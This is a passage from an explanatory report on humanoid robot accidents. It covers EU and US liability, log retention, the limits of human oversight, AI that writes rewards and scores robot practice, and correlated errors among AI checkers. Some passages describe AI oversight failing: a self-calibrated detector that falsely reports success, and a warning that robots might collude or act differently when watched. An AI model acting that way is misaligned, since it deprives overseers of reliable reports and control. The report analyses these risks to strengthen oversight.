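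General workplace law fills part of this gap. An EU directive from 1989 makes employers responsible for their workers' safety and training, and workers' own duties don't reduce that responsibility. The directive doesn't specifically cover the authority of someone overseeing AI, but national governments could add such a rule. The AI Act still allows countries to protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

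Article 14 could also apply to a robot's software because the act treats AI intended for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as high-risk. If a company sold software that did this with the robot's video, Articles 14 and 26 would apply to that software directly from 2 December 2027. None of these duties is in force in March 2027, when the accident happens.

### Compensation for the injured worker

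The new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that a company was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies to products, including software, that reach the market after that date.

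The worker could therefore claim against the robot's maker and, if the model was defective, the model's supplier. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. Suppliers of free, open-source software are exempt if they provide it outside any commercial activity, so a maker that builds on such a model may have to pay alone.

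A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of one, so the maker in the example can't avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe in February.

The maker could also argue in its defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence shouldn't succeed merely because the maker never tested the policy with a mannequin beside the shelf. It would be more plausible if the swing depended on a combination of lighting and posture that no known test would have found. Countries can restrict this defence.

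If somebody else modifies the robot, the European Union's directive applies product safety law's threshold for a substantial modification, where there is one. The narrow definition in the Machinery Regulation may therefore also determine who pays. DataGuidance notes that a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification, and that the modified robot then counts as newly on the market.

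National law governs claims against the employer. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance would pay the worker, and she generally couldn't sue her employer unless it had injured her intentionally.

### Which records the law preserves

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years. The robot must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Software that performs safety functions and has self-evolving behaviour must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for one year.

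These rules leave gaps in the evidence about the accident. The arm's policy may not count as safety software, so the five-year log might not show which version of the policy was running. The robot must collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but the regulation sets no period for keeping that evidence. It also doesn't expressly require anyone to save the operator's video or the number of other robots waiting.

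The worker can't simply ask for the logs either. Under the regulation, the one-year and five-year records may be used only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. Under the liability directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It isn't clear how courts will reconcile these rules when the evidence is one of these logs.

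The directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the data on safety decisions may be gone after one year. An employer can prevent this by contractually requiring the maker to preserve all relevant data, including the operator's video, as soon as anyone reports an injury or near miss. The worker's representatives should get a copy, because both the maker and the employer may benefit from blaming the worker.

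### The United States, and the comparison with China

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors would often have to rely on this general duty. They would need to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible measure would have reduced it. Public warnings from safety engineers about falling humanoids make it harder for an employer to claim ignorance.

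The law also requires employees to follow safety rules, but OSHA doesn't fine them for breaking them. An employer must report an injury to OSHA within 24 hours if the worker is admitted to hospital as an inpatient. A broken wrist that a clinic treats the same day doesn't require such a report, so a lack of reported humanoid accidents wouldn't prove that nobody had been hurt.

Workers' compensation insurance usually pays for an injured worker's treatment and part of her lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, she usually can't sue her employer, but she can sue the maker, the integrator or a separate company that employs the remote operator. State product liability law generally recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. To prove a design defect in many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a lower force limit, would have prevented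 the injury. Most states reduce damages by her share of the blame, which gives the maker a reason to argue that she stood too close to the robot.

OSHA-recognised laboratories mainly test and certify types of product. They can also inspect a machine where it is installed, as one laboratory did with Digit. But passing such an inspection doesn't show that a remote operator has enough time or information to prevent an injury.

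One comparison, that China certifies the robot's intelligence while North America certifies the workplace, oversimplifies the North American system and confuses China's standards with certification. In North America, laboratories also certify products, and no federal body approves a workplace as safe for humanoids. China set out a standards system for humanoids in 2026, but a standard can describe how to test a robot's perception or decisions without requiring any robot to pass. Certifying intelligence would require a body that tests each model and a rule that keeps those that fail out of use.

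### When human oversight exists only on paper

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a show on her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring automation. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

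The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human overseer absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology. The safety driver neglected a real duty, but a remote operator with 25 robots could do everything right and still be blamed, because the log would record the operator's answer just before the injury.

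EU lawmakers can reply that their rules anticipate this problem. Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and work rates set by the machine. The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to perform their own safety functions, so a maker can't substitute a remote supervisor for a working force limiter.

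Critics doubt that better-designed oversight is enough. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that such policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable, and that institutions should have to show that oversight works before relying on it. Green studied decisions in settings like courts and public services, where people usually have more than half a second to respond, so his argument applies at least as strongly to overseeing a moving robot arm.

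The critics are right that evidence is missing. Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor, a minimum time to respond or a test that overseers must pass. Fixed numbers would be hard to write into law, because a robot that sorts towels needs less attention than one that carries hot pans. Lawmakers could instead require evidence that a person can prevent each hazard that a maker or employer expects them to prevent.

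To test for the accident, the maker could place a mannequin beside the shelf without warning the operators and have the robot ask which edge to grip. If operators answer without noticing the mannequin in four of 20 trials, the maker shouldn't count them as protection for the worker in its safety case. The maker would also have to check whether the camera showed the mannequin and whether operators felt free to refuse to answer while other robots were waiting.

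If the operators failed because of the camera or the queue, whoever chose the camera and set the staffing should be responsible. An operator who saw the worker on the screen and told the robot to pull anyway should still answer for that choice.

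## Which of these tasks could AI take over, and which would people keep?

A company can be accountable for a robot's mistakes and still let software do most of the work of preparing and supervising it. People do each of these tasks today for one of three reasons: machines can't yet do it well, the task consists of deciding what people want, or somebody has to be accountable for the result. The first reason can disappear as AI improves. The other two will probably last, but the work they require of people may take far fewer hours.

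If nobody would mind handing a task to a machine that did it as well as the best person, then ability is the only obstacle, as with putting containers back on a shelf between trials. Choosing how clean a pan must be is different, because the standard depends on what the resident wants. AI could learn to predict a resident's wishes, but if two parents disagree about letting the robot into the nursery, it has no agreed wish to predict until they settle the matter. Other tasks need someone who can be held accountable. AI can draft the declaration that a robot complies with machinery law, but it can't pay compensation if the declaration is wrong.

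| | Machines can't yet do it well | People must decide | Someone must be accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Turning a request into training code; listing hazards | What counts as finished; whose wishes come first | Approving the places and tasks |
| Testing | Resetting scenes; scoring attempts; finding unusual conditions | How much remaining risk is acceptable | Signing the safety case |
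| Improving | Demonstrating, correcting, retraining and repairing | Whether more caution is worth less speed | Releasing an update |
| Supervising | Answering routine questions; noticing hazards | Whether a stranger may look into the home | Restarting robots after an injury |

A job may need a person for more than one reason. A remote assistant who tells the robot which edge to grip is making up for its lack of ability, but only the owner can tell it which letters to throw away. Most of the hours people work fall in the first column, where AI has also made the most progress.

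### AI that writes the rewards

Experts used to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training, by hand. *Eureka* (2023) introduced a system that gives this job to a language model:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. The experiments used 16 at a time.
2. The software trains a policy with each one in simulation.
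3. A separate fitness function, such as the distance walked, measures how well each policy did the task.
4. The model receives training statistics for the best candidate, writes new versions, and repeats the process.

The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that the resulting rewards beat experts' rewards on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments and ten types of robot body, with an average improvement of 52%.

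Good simulation scores didn't guarantee that a robot could walk. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot dog made no forward progress on real ground when trained with one reward written by Eureka's language model, used without varied training conditions or a safety instruction. A successor, DrEureka, also had the language model choose how much to vary physical properties such as friction during training. Its best policy walked at 1.83 metres a second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed one. A newer system for humanoids, InterEvolve, succeeded 86.5% of the time across eight families of tasks, while a human-written reward led to success 18.0% of the time.

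People still supplied the fitness function in the original Eureka experiments. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's inability to define good performance for itself a serious limitation. Li and colleagues describe a comparison in which nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling humanoids earned more than 75% of a reference reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. *RDA* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having a model look at the robot's movements as well as the numbers.

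In newer experiments, AI also writes the fitness function. In a Eureka-style comparison in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds both the simulated environment and the evaluator. This saves work, but an engineer who accepts the evaluator without reading it also leaves the definition of success to the model.

### Robots that reset and score their own practice

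Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can also manage practice on real robots. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) connected them to eight stations, each with a pair of robot arms. People provided a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and set targets for the accuracy and speed of the scoring. The agents used these to write programs that scored attempts, reset the scene and kept the arms within safe limits. They then revised the programs after human feedback. Once the researchers had locked this code, the agents read research papers, changed the training methods and tested the results on the robots without human help.

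The agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time, with up to eight retries, at tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. If eight attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time on each would reach 99%. For the hardest tasks, the reset put the robot just before the difficult step, so the 99% figure doesn't measure the whole job.

All three coding agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation by writing control programs, but two of them failed it on real robots. The agents could then also train neural networks. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for block pushing from about five hours to two, though the computation used grew faster than the number of robots. People still operated the fleet, and the paper thanks five of them for this work.

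Automated systems are therefore beginning to take over resetting and scoring from people, at least for fixed arms at a prepared table. Li and colleagues cite another system that ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. A walking humanoid is harder to reset because it may fall, possibly onto the object it was supposed to pick up.

Choosing the best policy is a separate skill. The system in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) keeps the goal fixed and doesn't let the agents that edit the training code measure the results. An operator can leave it running, but in the one series of policies Yu measured, the system didn't choose better versions than a person did.

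### Project Fetch and what followed

In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The company randomly split them into two teams of four and gave only one team access to its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, while the other completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

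The team with Claude made two mistakes that bear on which tasks AI could take over. It told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and the organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. It also trained its detector to look for a green ball, then placed the ball on green artificial grass. AI could have caught the first mistake, which was an arithmetic error. The second was about how to specify the goal, and a more capable programmer could have carried out the same poor specification faster.

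In a follow-up reported in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone. It took an average of nine minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other team. A researcher connected the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. Claude still couldn't control the ball well enough to fetch it, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that could.

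These are Anthropic's results for its own product, and the comparison is with novices. The approvals may have provided little oversight, because the model wrote about 1,000 lines of code, far more than anyone could carefully review in the time available.

Other experiments using AI had mixed results. Li and colleagues report that the RoboCoach agent revised the training code for four real-robot tasks, and its policies succeeded 68% of the time, while reference policies with the same budget succeeded 51% of the time. But in a case study at a company that programs industrial robots, four engineers finished only four of 21 tasks on time with a coding agent, compared with 14 without it. When using the agent, they missed being able to see the robot's movements in their usual simulation tool. When agents can choose their method, they seldom train a policy. Li and colleagues count only six attempts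 to do so among 1,489 sampled from *Embodied First Exam* (2026).

AI that gets better at improving robots would be a larger change. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) finds that few systems update their own improvement procedure, and that even fewer have been shown to make later improvement more effective by doing so. People still design most of the process by which robots learn.

### What the deployment forecasts disagree about

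Elon Musk wants Tesla to reach its target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*. His earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* reports that in January 2025 he promised 10,000 robots that year, but a year later he reported having several hundred.

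Humanoids will need at least eight more years before they can install wiring, weld, paint or polish in car factories, according to a forecast in an industry commentary from City News Service. This is consistent with Musk's target, because Tesla could build a million robots that only carry and sort things.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, raises a more basic objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that skilled handling depends on a rich sense of touch, which videos of people working don't record. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

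The sharpest disagreement is over whether more data will make robots' hands dexterous. City News Service estimates that a general model needs tens of millions of hours of real robot experience, and that only about 500,000 hours are available worldwide. Tesla's planned Optimus Academy would produce ten million hours in 100 days if it ran at 100,000 robot-hours a day. If Brooks is right, those hours will do little for dexterity unless the robots' hands record touch.

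Li and colleagues describe experiments that support each side. In one, programs that used force measurements opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each task. Without those measurements, the same model opened the drawer four times and turned the handle once. In another, a newer language model raised success at a simulated nut-assembly task from 9% to 100% with the same robot interface. Better sensing and better models can both help, but neither experiment used a humanoid hand in daily work.

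Musk's timetable also depends on durability, because more data won't stop a finger joint from wearing out. Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027. That plan depends less on dexterity, because the robot's grippers mainly have to hold containers, and more on approval to work near people. None of these forecasts specifies how much human help the robots will need, so Musk could meet his production target even if each robot still needed an operator's help several times a day.

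### More robots can mean more human work

Suppose each robot comes to need a tenth as many interventions while the fleet grows a hundredfold. The total number of interventions still rises tenfold:

new total = old total × 100 × 1/10 = 10 × old total

The table starts with 1,000 robots that each need ten two-minute interventions a day. The figures are invented and leave out waiting time and breaks.

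| Case | Robots | Human interventions per robot per day | Minutes each | Eight-hour shifts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Tenfold improvement | 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 417 |
| Tenfold improvement, but harder problems remain | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 2,083 |
| Hundredfold improvement | 100,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 42 |
| Tenfold improvement, and AI answers 95% of calls | 100,000 | 0.05 | 2 | 21 |

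The third row is plausible because makers will probably solve the easy problems first. The last row doesn't require the robots to improve further, so the future of operators' jobs depends heavily on whether another AI can answer in their place. Total human work would also grow less than tenfold if customers didn't want 100,000 robots, or if larger teams of operators spent less time idle.

A maker can also lower the number of interventions by making its robots ask for help less often. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety, so fewer interventions are an improvement only if unnoticed failures don't rise.

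Other jobs grow at different rates. The amount of repair work depends on how many robots are working and how fast they wear out. At one technician for every 50 robots, a fleet of 100,000 would need 2,000 technicians even if nobody ever answered a call. The work of setting up workflows depends more on the number of sites. A safety case for one design can cover many identical robots, although each new version and type of site needs more testing.

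More oversight jobs wouldn't necessarily mean more jobs overall. If each of the 99,000 extra robots did half of one worker's job, they would do the work of 49,500 people, but the tenfold improvement in the table creates 375 more operator shifts a day. Those shifts could also be in another country, and they may not go to the warehouse workers who lose their jobs.

### When the tester misses what the designer missed

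A maker could have one AI model write the robot's rules, another test the robot and a third supervise it. But if all three fail to recognise that a certain bottle contains bleach, testing and supervision won't catch the first model's mistake. This can happen even if the models come from different companies, because they may have been trained on similar data.

Suppose two models each miss 10% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same hazard 1% of the time. More generally, if each misses a share *p* and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share both miss is

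*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.77, both miss the same 7.9% of hazards, nearly eight times as many as if their mistakes were independent. That correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from spotting bleach, so the calculation only illustrates the danger.

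Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those with the same developer or basic design.

A bad check can spread its mistakes into a robot's later work. Li and colleagues describe a simulated case in which an agent calibrated its own success detector on 16 attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The software saved the detector's results as facts for later use, and the agent finally scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

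The problem could also be deliberate. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots might learn to collude or to behave differently when people are watching. They present this as a long-term risk, not something deployed robots have done.

Defenders of automated oversight can reply that the checks don't have to share weaknesses. A maker can use models from different developers, give the tester sensors that the robot doesn't have, and stop the model that writes a policy from editing that policy's test. Li and colleagues describe a project in which one AI agent tried to break 25 simulations that other agents had built, and found a real defect in about three quarters of them. Separate agents can therefore help even if their mistakes aren't fully independent.

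People can check a random sample of what the AI approves, but they will probably miss rare mistakes. If the AI wrongly passes one attempt in 10,000, they need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one mistake. Reviewers should therefore also check cases chosen because they are dangerous. They need clear criteria too, because people can judge the same work differently. Li and colleagues report that when three people reviewed the same 30 AI-generated robot tasks, one passed 80%, another 63% and the third 41%.

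Where a sensor can measure the limit, simple monitors are the best protection against shared mistakes. Li and colleagues report 110 simulated trials designed to make a drone leave its permitted area. The language model refused 48 of the commands and a separate program blocked the other 62, so no drone left the area. The program could do this without interpreting the reason for a command. A similar monitor can stop a humanoid at a bedroom door, but it can't recognise bleach in an unlabelled bottle.

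The people who make these checks also need to keep their skills. In Anthropic's first experiment, participants on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the robot's software, though they never took one. To check their safety engineers' skills, robot makers could regularly have them diagnose a failure without AI before relying on their sign-off.
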